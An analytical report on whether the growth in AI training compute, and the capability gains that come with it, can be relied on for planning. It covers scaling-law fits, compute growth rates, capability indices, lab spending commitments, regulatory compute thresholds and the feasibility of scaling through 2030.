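# Compute-driven AI progress as a planning assumption: how far the scaling trend can be relied on

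## What is growing, and three claims that are called a law

Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting the numbers inside a large mathematical model, step by step, until it predicts text or performs tasks more accurately. The computing power, or compute, used to train the leading models has grown several-fold a year for more than a decade, and the models have become far more capable over the same period. Anyone who orders chips, plans a power line or drafts a statute around AI therefore needs to know whether they can assume that next year's leading models will be trained with several times more compute and will be correspondingly better.

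Calling that assumption an "AI law" is an analogy with Moore's law, the long-run doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The term is not established, and it conflates three claims that the philosopher Toby Ord has distinguished. A scaling law is a measured relation between the resources used to train a model and the model's error in predicting text. The compute trend is the growth over time in the compute that developers use. The value of scaling is the practical ability or money gained from a given increase in compute, such as a tenfold increase.

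Of the three claims, only the compute trend involves dates. A scaling law could still hold even if nobody could afford a larger model. Companies could also keep multiplying their compute while the error stopped falling at the expected rate, for instance because they had run out of good text. Scaling could also become less valuable while the law and the trend both held, if the remaining error lay in things that few users care about. Ord thinks the scaling laws may well hold, but argues that compute for pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) now grows more slowly, and that each tenfold increase brings less practical benefit than it did. A planner who wants to count on "correspondingly better" needs all three claims to hold.

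### The scaling law and a worked example

The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind, where Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted the results with this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average prediction error, measured in nats per token. A token is a word or a piece of one, and a lower loss means that the model gave more probability to the token that came next. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in training. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because natural text is never wholly predictable, and no amount of compute removes it. A/N^α is the penalty for having a model of finite size, and B/D^β is the penalty for a finite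 amount of training on a finite sample of text. Theory doesn't give values for the constants A, B, α and β, so researchers estimate them from the training runs.

Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For a fixed C, a larger model must therefore train on less text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion, and tested this with a model they named Chinchilla. It had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, and used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times the parameters and about a quarter of the text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests.

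It is safer to take the constants from a later refit, *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI, 2024), which estimated E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With Chinchilla's size and data, the size penalty is 0.081 and the data penalty is 0.075, for a loss of 1.974. If compute grows tenfold and the increase is split evenly, parameters and tokens each grow by the square root of ten, to about 221 billion and 4.4 trillion. The penalties then shrink to 0.055 and 0.049, and the loss falls to 1.921.

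Ten times the compute has removed 0.053 nats, less than 3 percent of the loss, which means the model now gives the correct next token about 5 percent more probability on average. The next tenfold increase removes only 0.035 nats. Under the optimal split, the part of the loss above the floor falls as C to the power −0.18, so each tenfold increase removes the same proportion of what is left, about a third. Halving that part of the loss takes roughly 49 times the compute. If compute grew fivefold a year, it would shrink by about a quarter a year.

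In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord points out how poor these returns are. On the curves that OpenAI published in 2020, halving the total loss took about a million times more compute. He calls the laws a proof of "poor but predictable scaling". But he also notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used around 70 times the compute of its predecessor and were noticeably better, and that the financial returns may rise much faster than any technical measure of quality.

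The formula cannot settle that, because it predicts only the loss. Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay prompted by GPT-3 in 2020, treats the loss curves as clean but the capabilities that each further drop in loss would bring as unknown. It adds that the standard benchmarks of the day had done little to predict what GPT-3 could write.

### What later work has corrected

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, had presented an earlier set of laws that led to quite different advice. Given ten times more compute, it recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times more text, whereas the 2022 result implies about 3.2 times more of each. Developers followed the earlier advice, and several of the largest models of the time were trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

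Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement mainly to how the OpenAI team set the learning rate, which governs how far each training step moves the parameters. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a different cause. The OpenAI team left the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers, out of its counts, and it worked largely with small models, in which those parameters are a large share of the total. When Pearce and Song simulated the 2022 law under these two conditions, the optimal model size grew as compute to the power 0.74 to 0.78, close to the 2020 exponent of 0.73 and far from the 2022 exponent of 0.50. They then checked this by training five tiny models. The same five runs gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language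 Models* (2024) also recovered a law close to the 2020 one by copying the OpenAI team's batch size and learning-rate schedule and leaving the model's last layer out of the count.

The 2020 relation between loss and compute also had no floor, so extrapolating it predicts endless improvement. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reports that a floorless curve fitted to small models in Pythia, a public family of language models, underestimated the loss of the 12-billion-parameter model by half a nat. Adding a floor cut the average error on held-out models from 22 to 6 percent in one version of the test.

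The 2022 paper also had faults. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of its data points from a published figure and found that the printed constants fitted them badly. One reason was rounding. The other was that the fitting software had stopped too early, which a lead author of the original paper confirmed. The paper also gave the exponent for optimal model size a range of 0.454 to 0.455, so narrow that it would have needed about 600,000 training runs. The faulty constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla itself had used 20, which is also what the refit gives. With the original constants, the tenfold increase in the worked example above would remove 0.067 nats instead of 0.053.

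None of this has overturned the advice to scale model size and data together. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) read the same figure again by another method and confirmed both the wide error range and an exponent of about 0.50. The advice is stable because, as the algebra in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with the budget so long as α and β are nearly equal. But the rule of 20 tokens per parameter minimizes only the training loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. A company that expects many users will train a smaller model on far more text, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

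The law is weakest at forecasting. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the 2022 formula on runs larger than those used to fit it, and the predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) partly explain why in *Ambiguous Fits*. A curve with a high floor and a steep descent can match a set of small runs about as well as one with a low floor and a gentle descent, and the two separate only at scales nobody has tried. For four published sets of training runs, they looked for every curve that fitted at least as well as the one the standard procedure returns, and extended these curves to 300 times the largest run. To reach a given loss, the most pessimistic curve needed between 14 and 146 times more compute than the most optimistic. Some of that spread comes from poor optimization in the standard procedure, but on synthetic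 data, two curves within 1 percent of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75. At fivefold growth a year, a 300-fold increase takes about three and a half years, well within the life of a power station or a chip factory.

### Which compute is growing

"Compute is growing" can refer to at least five quantities, which grow at different speeds. The first is the compute of one training run, measured as the total FLOP used to train a single model. The second is all the compute a lab uses, including experiments, abandoned runs and inference (running finished models for users). Final training runs account for only a minority of compute spending on research and development, according to a newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The third is the chips sold in a year, and the fourth is the world's stock of chips accumulated from those sales. The fifth is the capacity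 installed at the largest single site.

Capacity is the rate at which hardware can compute, not the total computation it performs. Analysts often express it in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power. With more capacity, the same training run takes less time. For example, according to Epoch AI, GPT-3's training run, which took two weeks in 2020, would take under two hours on xAI's Colossus supercomputer.

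Growth rates are given as either yearly factors or doubling times. A quantity that multiplies by g each year doubles every 12 ln 2 / ln g months. The estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, and the findings listed on its *AI scaling* page. Some are converted using the formula above.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| One frontier training run, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |
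| A lab's compute spending: Anthropic | 4× | 6 months |
| A lab's compute spending: OpenAI | 3× | 7.6 months |
| Computing power of chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| World compute capacity, over one year | 2.6× | 8.7 months |
| Largest single site, since August 2024 | 3.3× | 7 months |

Confusing one row with another soon leads to large planning errors. Over three years, growth of five times a year multiplies a quantity by 125, while growth of 2.5 times a year multiplies it by about 16. The levels differ as much as the rates. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known site, has about 1.5 million H100e, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025. Training runs therefore have some room to grow faster than the supply of chips, but only by using a larger share of the stock or lasting longer.

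The most relevant series for planners is the training compute of frontier models. Epoch AI estimates the compute of each notable model from public information and fits an exponential to the largest. It estimates that frontier training compute has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. Its central estimate of the growth rate is five times a year, with a 90 percent range of four to six. Over three years, that range spreads from 64-fold to 216-fold growth. Estimates for other periods are somewhat lower. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts growth for notable models since 2010 at 4.4 times a year. In a 2024 report, Epoch AI recommended four to five times a year as the baseline expectation for future growth, before any allowance for bottlenecks or speed-ups.

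Three factors have driven the growth in training compute. Using data from 2018 onwards, Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips in a run grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of the run by 1.53, and the speed of the chips by 1.41. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40 percent of the growth, longer runs for about a third, and faster chips, the component closest to Moore's law, for the rest. Most of the growth therefore came from decisions to buy more chips and run them for longer. The three factors multiply to only about 3.6 times a year, below the 4.2 times that the same analysis finds for training compute directly, because some models lack data on one factor or another. The estimate for chip speed also smooths over the jumps that come with each new generation of hardware, as Epoch AI acknowledges, although a model with steps gave a similar yearly average.

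The series is seriously weak at its recent end because, since early 2025, companies have disclosed few figures from which anyone could estimate the compute of their closed models. Epoch AI itself has noted how limited the recent data are. The largest run in its published summary is still Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. One more year of fivefold growth would have produced a run of about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The summary includes no run that large, which might mean that growth has slowed or only that companies have stopped publishing, and the public data are not enough to determine which. The claim that compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020 is therefore well supported for the first five years and partly an assumption after that.

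### How capability is measured

Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do, so most discussion of the capability trend relies on one of two other measures. Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, introduced one of them, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It expresses capability as a length of task. METR collects tasks, mostly in software and research, and times skilled people on them. The original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Each model then attempts each task about eight times. A logistic regression predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the fitted curve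 crosses 50 percent. The original paper put it at about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that time horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

A two-hour horizon means that the model has even odds of completing tasks, of the kinds in the test, that take a person two hours. It does not mean that the model works for two hours, or that it reliably completes everything a person could do in that time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also includes horizons for an 80 percent success rate, which suit a planner who needs dependable work. The estimates also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January 2026, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, and the one for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days, although the models had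 not changed.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) requires no human timings. It combines scores from many existing benchmarks, using a method that educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out the approach. Each model has one unknown, its capability, and each benchmark has two, its difficulty and its slope s. The current version in Epoch AI's *Methodology* links them as follows:

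expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how sharply scores rise around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but a model needs about 35 points of capability to go from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimates all the unknowns together with Bayesian methods, which give each model a range as well as a central value. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent, since scores near 0 or 100 percent provide little information.

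The index's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so scores are meaningful only relative to one another. New data can also shift old scores slightly. When the index was launched, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, the recent pace of 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months. The index also has the same faults as its benchmarks. Developers can tune their models to well-known tests and choose which results to publish, and Epoch AI's own test runs and independent leaderboards only partly offset this.

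Epoch AI fits the index to benchmark scores alone, without assuming anything about a model's compute or release date. Plotting the index against training compute is therefore a fair test of the value of scaling, at least for models whose compute is known, which excludes most of the newest closed models.

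## What a plan built on the trend assumes

Data centers take a year or two to build, so anyone planning for a given level of compute has to commit money before knowing whether the growth will come. Such a plan often rests on a single figure, such as growth of four times a year. That figure bundles several assumptions, because the compute of a lab's largest training run is the product of four quantities:

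C = S × P × F × T

C is again training compute. S is the lab's yearly spending on compute, and P is price-performance, the number of operations one dollar buys. F is the fraction of the lab's compute that the largest run uses while it lasts, and T is the length of that run in years. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year and gets 7 × 10^17 useful operations per dollar, roughly what an H100 delivers when rented at $2 an hour and run at 40 percent of its peak speed. If the largest run uses a fifth of the lab's compute for three months, it takes 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, a little less than Grok 4's training took.

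### Four factors and a fifth assumption

Because the four factors multiply, their growth rates multiply too. The table shows one way to reach fourfold growth, and what happens if a single factor stops growing. The growth in run length comes from the Epoch AI analysis described above. The growth in price-performance comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which says AI chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. The doubling of spending is an assumption.

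| Factor | Growth per year as planned | Growth per year if runs stop getting longer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending | 2× | 2× |
| Price-performance | 1.3× | 1.3× |
| Share given to the largest run | 1× | 1× |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1× |
| Training compute | 4.0× | 2.6× |
| Training compute after three years | 63× | 18× |

With run length fixed, the lab needs about four years and four months to get the 63-fold increase it expected in three. To make up the difference with money, it would have to triple its spending every year, and by the third year it would be paying 3.6 times what it had budgeted. Growth also drops to 2.6 times a year if each of the four yearly factors comes in 10 percent below plan.

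Growth in run length could realistically stop, since a three-month training run that lengthened by half every year would last about two years after five years. The share of compute that goes to training also has a ceiling, and labs don't fully control it. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a company first decides how much compute to buy, and customer demand then determines how much is left for training. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing suggests that the research share has been rising. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, training, research and internal use took at least 66 percent of the company's compute bill in the first half of 2026, up from at least 52 percent a year earlier. A 66 percent share can grow by about half at most, and that would leave no compute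 for customers.

That leaves price-performance, which depends mainly on chip makers, and spending, the only factor without a fixed ceiling. If share and run length both stop growing and chips improve by 30 percent a year, fourfold growth requires spending to triple every year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. But the hyperscalers, which build much of the capacity that labs rent, have been raising their capital expenditure by only about 70 percent a year. Epoch AI expects this to increase the world's compute only two- to threefold a year. If two labs that together had a fifth of the world's compute quadrupled their compute every year while the total tripled, they would hold about 80 percent of the total within five years.

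The fifth assumption is that capability will keep answering to compute as it has so far. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put this assumption into an equation:

growth of time horizon = c × growth of compute

Both growth rates are logarithmic, and compute means all the computing a lab uses for research and training. The constant c combines two effects: larger training runs produce more capable models, and more compute for experiments speeds up algorithmic progress. The equation holds only if c keeps the value it had between 2019 and 2025. Progress could be slower than the equation predicts if extra compute begins to produce less improvement, or faster if AI systems speed up research so much that compute no longer limits it. The model excludes the second possibility by assumption.

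### Who makes the bet

Labs make this assumption when they sign contracts for computing capacity. OpenAI's chief financial officer wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) that securing compute requires "commitments made years in advance". The company's data center power capacity was 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its computing power grew faster, by about four times a year, to 1.7 million H100 equivalents, because newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is "low double-digit" GW. If that means 12 GW at the end of the year, power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, slightly slower than the roughly threefold annual growth from 2023 to 2025.

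OpenAI's annualized revenue also roughly tripled each year, from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025. Friar takes this as a sign that compute determines how many customers the company can serve, and believes that more compute would have brought faster growth. But the fact that compute and revenue grew together doesn't prove she is right, because revenue also pays for compute, as she acknowledges in her account of the business.

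The spending plans have changed much more than the capacity figures. OpenAI outlined $1.4 trillion of infrastructure commitments in 2025, but *OpenAI cuts compute spending target to $600bn by 2030* (National Technology News) reports that in February 2026 it told investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. By July the projection had risen to $750 billion, according to Hess (2026) in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. A company presentation from the same month gave a total of about $856 billion, but Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cautions that this total covers "computing power and infrastructure" and may not be comparable with the February target. The most recent figure, from a Wall Street Journal report in early December, is again about $750 billion.

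The contracts OpenAI has signed and disclosed imply somewhat less spending, $614 billion by 2030, according to an estimate by Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler reported in IT之家's *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元，低于此前 7500 亿美元传闻*. He assumed that every project would run on schedule, and expected yearly spending to peak at $184 billion in 2031. The largest agreements, with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, generally last five to eight years. OpenAI's costs under them rise as the capacity comes into service, so a delay in opening a data center also delays the spending.

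Suppliers then plan on these orders. Oracle has contracts to provide OpenAI with 6 GW, most of it still under development, and a total order backlog of $638 billion, according to 鲍 and 张 in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足”*. The cloud company CoreWeave has a backlog of about $104 billion and aims for more than 8 GW by 2030, funded mainly by debt, customer prepayments and new shares. The chip designer Broadcom plans to deploy 1.3 GW of OpenAI's custom chip in its 2027 financial year. Such backlogs are weak evidence that demand will arrive, because they can depend heavily on one customer's forecast. Moerdler values OpenAI's agreement with Oracle at about $300 billion, which would be nearly half of Oracle's backlog.

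Utilities have to decide how much generation and grid capacity to build for the same customers. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the US regulator of interstate electricity, ordered six regional grid operators to explain or reform their rules for connecting data centers and other large users. Part of the dispute is over who should pay for the new equipment. Anthropic has promised to pay for all grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers, but it is still working out what to do about leased capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. This exception is large because Anthropic rents most of its compute.

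Forecasters use the labs' plans too. To project time horizons, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections to 2030 in their equation and assumed that price-performance would keep improving as it had since 2018. They took the spending projections from a 2025 press report, and OpenAI has changed its plans several times since. A timeline built this way needs updating whenever the lab revises its budget.

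### Fixed thresholds in a growing trend

Regulators have the opposite problem, because a compute threshold in law goes out of date if the trend continues. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains the practical attraction of such thresholds: a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, a regulator can verify it afterwards, and a high threshold spares small companies and universities.

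The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities great enough to pose systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission and meet extra duties, including evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents, although it can try to show that its model poses no such risk. The Act counts cumulative compute, including compute used for fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and for generating synthetic data. Most public estimates count only the final pretraining run, so a model can exceed the legal threshold even if its published estimate is below it.

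Grok 4 used about 50 times the Act's compute threshold in July 2025. At fivefold growth a year, a 50-fold increase takes about two years and five months, so the leading models would have crossed the threshold in early 2023, before the Act existed. The threshold therefore no longer separates the leading models from those a couple of years behind.

Algorithmic progress also weakens the threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better methods have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a capability that needed 10^25 FLOP when the Act was adopted would need only about 6 × 10^23 three years later, far too little to trigger the presumption. The law would cover a growing number of models that are no longer exceptional, while missing some that have the capabilities that once caused concern. The article recommends using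 a threshold only as a first filter, with a procedure for updating it, and the AI Act does allow the Commission to amend the figure. In the United States, two early thresholds failed for political reasons. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that had introduced the first one, and California's governor vetoed a bill containing another.

### The unequal cost of error

Buying too much compute can bankrupt a lab, while buying too little may mean turning customers away. Amodei explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast how Anthropic weighed these risks. Its revenue had grown about tenfold a year, reaching roughly $10 billion on an annualized basis by the start of 2026. Two more years of that growth would bring it to $1 trillion at the end of 2027. To serve that demand, the company would have to commit in advance to about $1 trillion of compute a year for five years. If revenue then came to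 only $800 billion, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on earth" that could prevent bankruptcy. Revenue would be only $250 billion if it grew fivefold a year, or $100 billion if the tenfold growth came a year late. Anthropic therefore bought enough compute for what he called "pretty strong upside worlds", but not for a full tenfold increase, and accepted that it might have to turn customers away.

In Amodei's simplified model of the industry, half of a lab's compute serves customers and the other half goes to research and training. Each dollar spent on serving customers brings in three dollars of revenue. Suppose a lab has $45 billion of revenue, a $30 billion compute bill, and no wages or other costs. It expects demand to triple next year, so it signs contracts that triple its compute.

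| Compute paid for | Customer demand | Revenue | Profit or loss | Compute left for research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90B | $135B, on time | $135B | +$45B | $45B |
| $90B | $45B, a year late | $45B | −$45B | $75B |
| $30B | $135B, on time | $45B to $90B | +$15B to +$60B | $15B to none |

When growth is a year late, the lab's loss equals its revenue. It still has $75 billion of compute for research, so the money isn't wasted if investors will cover the loss. The lab in the last row ordered no extra compute. It stays profitable but turns away at least $45 billion of business, and it can serve more customers only by cutting research, which puts its next model at risk.

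Lead times make overbuying worse. With a two-year lead time, the lab in the second row orders the following year's compute before it discovers the shortfall. If it tripled its order again, to $270 billion, and demand reaches only $135 billion, it loses another $135 billion.

How badly this would hurt a real lab depends on its contracts and its cash. Friar wrote that OpenAI commits capital in stages as demand appears, and builds flexibility into its agreements. Anthropic seems to have less room. Reuters reported in September (via IBTimes UK) that the company expected to spend at least $518 billion on compute over a decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. But its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). An amended filing in November listed $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations,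 mostly for computing (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* estimates that Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand. It could therefore survive one very bad year, but it needs a great deal of revenue to meet its obligations through 2030.

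Demand could easily arrive late even if the models keep improving. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026), written from experience with large businesses, says many of them still run basic applications and a handful of agents. This is one practitioner's impression, but if it is right, more training compute would not necessarily shorten the delay.

Anthropic's best-documented error so far has instead been to plan for too little growth. Amodei said in May 2026, according to the French technology site Clubic, that the company had planned for tenfold annual growth but that revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of about 80 times in the first quarter. Annualizing exaggerates the miss, because tripling in one quarter leads to 81-fold growth over a year only if it happens four quarters in a row. But Anthropic did run short of compute. It agreed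 to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, more than it had spent on compute in all of 2025, and Epoch AI suspects that it paid a large premium. In its filing, Anthropic still described customer demand as greater than the available compute.

Growth then slowed sharply. According to thezvi, Anthropic's revenue rose 45 percent in the third quarter, which is about 4.4-fold annualized. Within two quarters, growth had fallen from far above the plan to less than half the planned rate, while the company was buying capacity 12 to 18 months ahead.

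OpenAI may now be facing the more dangerous error. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged since September and nearly 20 percent below its internal outlook for the quarter, according to a December Wall Street Journal report relayed with hostile commentary by Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026). Two flat months are too few to show that growth has stopped. But OpenAI expects revenue to reach $105 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), which would require average revenue over the year to be more than twice the November rate.

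## The case that the trend will hold to 2030

The main reason to plan on continued growth is that researchers have looked for something that would stop it before 2030 and have not clearly found it. Epoch AI published a detailed search, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, in August 2024. The largest training runs then used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Six more years of fourfold annual growth would bring that to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which exceeds GPT-4's compute by the same factor that GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. Epoch AI examined whether anyone could assemble the power, chips and data for a run that large.

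### The largest run that 2030 could support

Epoch AI examined four constraints: electric power, chip production, training data and latency. Latency is the minimum time a model takes to process one batch of training examples. Many batches have to be processed one after another, so latency limits how much training a lab can do in a few months, however many chips it owns.

For power and chips, Epoch AI first projected the total supply in 2030 from the plans and forecasts of utilities, chip makers and analysts. It then estimated what share of that supply one developer could devote to a single run, and converted that share into FLOP using expected improvements in hardware and assuming the run would last two to nine months. For example, it expected US data centers to have about 30 GW for AI in 2030. If the best-supplied company had a third of that and put 80 percent of its share into one run,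 the run could draw about 8 GW, which is more than the 6 GW or so that a run on trend would need.

To set the data limit, Epoch AI estimated the stock of usable text, images and video, then used the scaling law's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter to calculate the largest model that stock could train. It gave each uncertain input a range of values and ran simulations across those ranges, linking inputs that would probably move together, such as growth in power capacity and chip production. The tightest of the four limits then determined the largest feasible run.

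Epoch AI estimated that power would allow training runs of 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP, chips 10^29 to 5 × 10^30, data 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32, and latency 3 × 10^30 to 10^32. Power was therefore the tightest constraint, followed by chips, while data was the most uncertain. Epoch concluded that runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, the size the trend predicts, would likely be feasible by the end of the decade. The low ends of the power, chip and data ranges fall below that figure, so the estimates don't justify a stronger word than "likely".

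Some of the assumptions were cautious. The estimate left out synthetic data (training material that AI models generate) and assumed that nobody would build more power capacity than utilities and independent analysts already expected. It was more generous in assuming that a single training run could use about 26 percent of the world's AI chips, with a range of 16 to 40 percent. That figure was based on Google's estimated share of the world's chips in early 2024 and the assumption that a company could put 80 percent of its compute into training.

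The 80 percent figure partly assumes the conclusion, because it depends on training compute quadrupling every year. If serving last year's model takes as much compute as training it did, quadrupling leaves four-fifths of the total for the new model, while doubling leaves two-thirds. That difference is small, but labs also spend most of their research compute on experiments and abandoned runs. A later Epoch AI estimate puts an individual frontier run in 2025 at only about 2.5 percent of installed capacity. The 2024 limits therefore describe what a lab could do if it gave nearly all its compute to one model.

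They also leave out the decision to spend the money. The chips for a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI did not analyze willingness to pay, but it argued that the payoff could be large enough. Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so AI that could replace even a fraction of their labor might justify trillions of dollars of investment. Epoch AI suggested that investors might be convinced if a model such as GPT-5 brought in more than $20 billion in its first year. OpenAI's annualized revenue from all its products passed $20 billion in 2025.

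A run that was feasible when Epoch AI wrote could become impossible if nobody orders the equipment in time. Developers who want more power than utilities have forecast need to plan three to five years ahead, and new transmission lines typically take about ten. To have extra power in 2030, developers would have to commit by about 2027.

### The 2025 projections and what followed

In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* made continued scaling its default forecast. It examined how each input had grown and why, then assumed the growth would continue unless there was an obvious reason it could not. It considered investment, data, chips and energy and found no single compelling reason for growth to stop. Google DeepMind, which has an interest in the answer, commissioned the report, but the conclusions are Epoch AI's own.

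On these assumptions, training compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year. The leading models of 2030 are trained on clusters that cost about $200 billion, close to 1 percent of US GDP in 2025, and the largest runs draw about 10 GW. If lab revenues keep tripling every year, they pass hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, giving investors evidence at each stage that the spending is worthwhile. The report puts the largest run in 2030 at about 10^29 FLOP, and also at 1,000 times the compute of the leading models of 2025. These figures aren't quite consistent, because 10^29 FLOP is about 200 times the compute of Grok 4, one of those 2025 models.

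Epoch AI named three credible reasons why events might depart from the trend. Investors could lose confidence or governments could regulate tightly. Supplies for AI clusters, especially chips and energy, could fall short. Finally, AI could automate much of AI research, as in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. Automation could make capability grow faster than forecast without extra compute. A planner who had bought compute based on the trend would then have the right amount of hardware but would underestimate what it could do.

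More than a year later, most of the inputs are growing at least as fast as the report projected. The table compares the report's rates with estimates that Epoch AI had published by November 2026.

| Quantity | Growth per year in the 2025 report | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier models | 4× to 5× | 5×, since 2020 |
| Cost of training a frontier model | 2× to 3× | 3.5× |
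| World's installed AI compute | 2.3× | 2.6×, over one year |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.3× | 1.49×, since 2023 |

Installed compute is the best test of the four because its estimate covers a single recent year. The training compute figure is a weak test because most of the runs behind it took place before the report came out. Training costs are estimated to grow faster than projected, so a budget based on the lower rate could be far too small. At 2.5 times a year, the middle of the projected range, costs multiply by about 100 in five years, while at 3.5 times they multiply by about 525. Part of the gap may arise because the two estimates cover different periods.

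Revenue has so far supported the projection. OpenAI's annualized revenue grew roughly 2.5-fold from 2025 to November 2026, within the two- to threefold range that *AI in 2030* found for the largest developers, and Anthropic's grew faster. However, OpenAI's revenue was flat for two months in the autumn. This matters more for this argument than for most, because the argument relies on revenue to justify each new round of spending.

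Epoch AI also argued that companies had shown they were willing to pay for the next generation of clusters, some of which were already under construction, and that spending plans supported the trend until at least 2028. Meta's Hyperion data center, one of the largest planned sites, should have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, according to Epoch AI. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 40 percent of that speed, the whole site could do about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP of training in 100 days. If the largest run grew fourfold a year from the end of 2023, it would reach about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP by January 2028. Hyperion alone would therefore be enough to keep the largest run on trend into 2028, provided that Meta used the whole site to train a single model.

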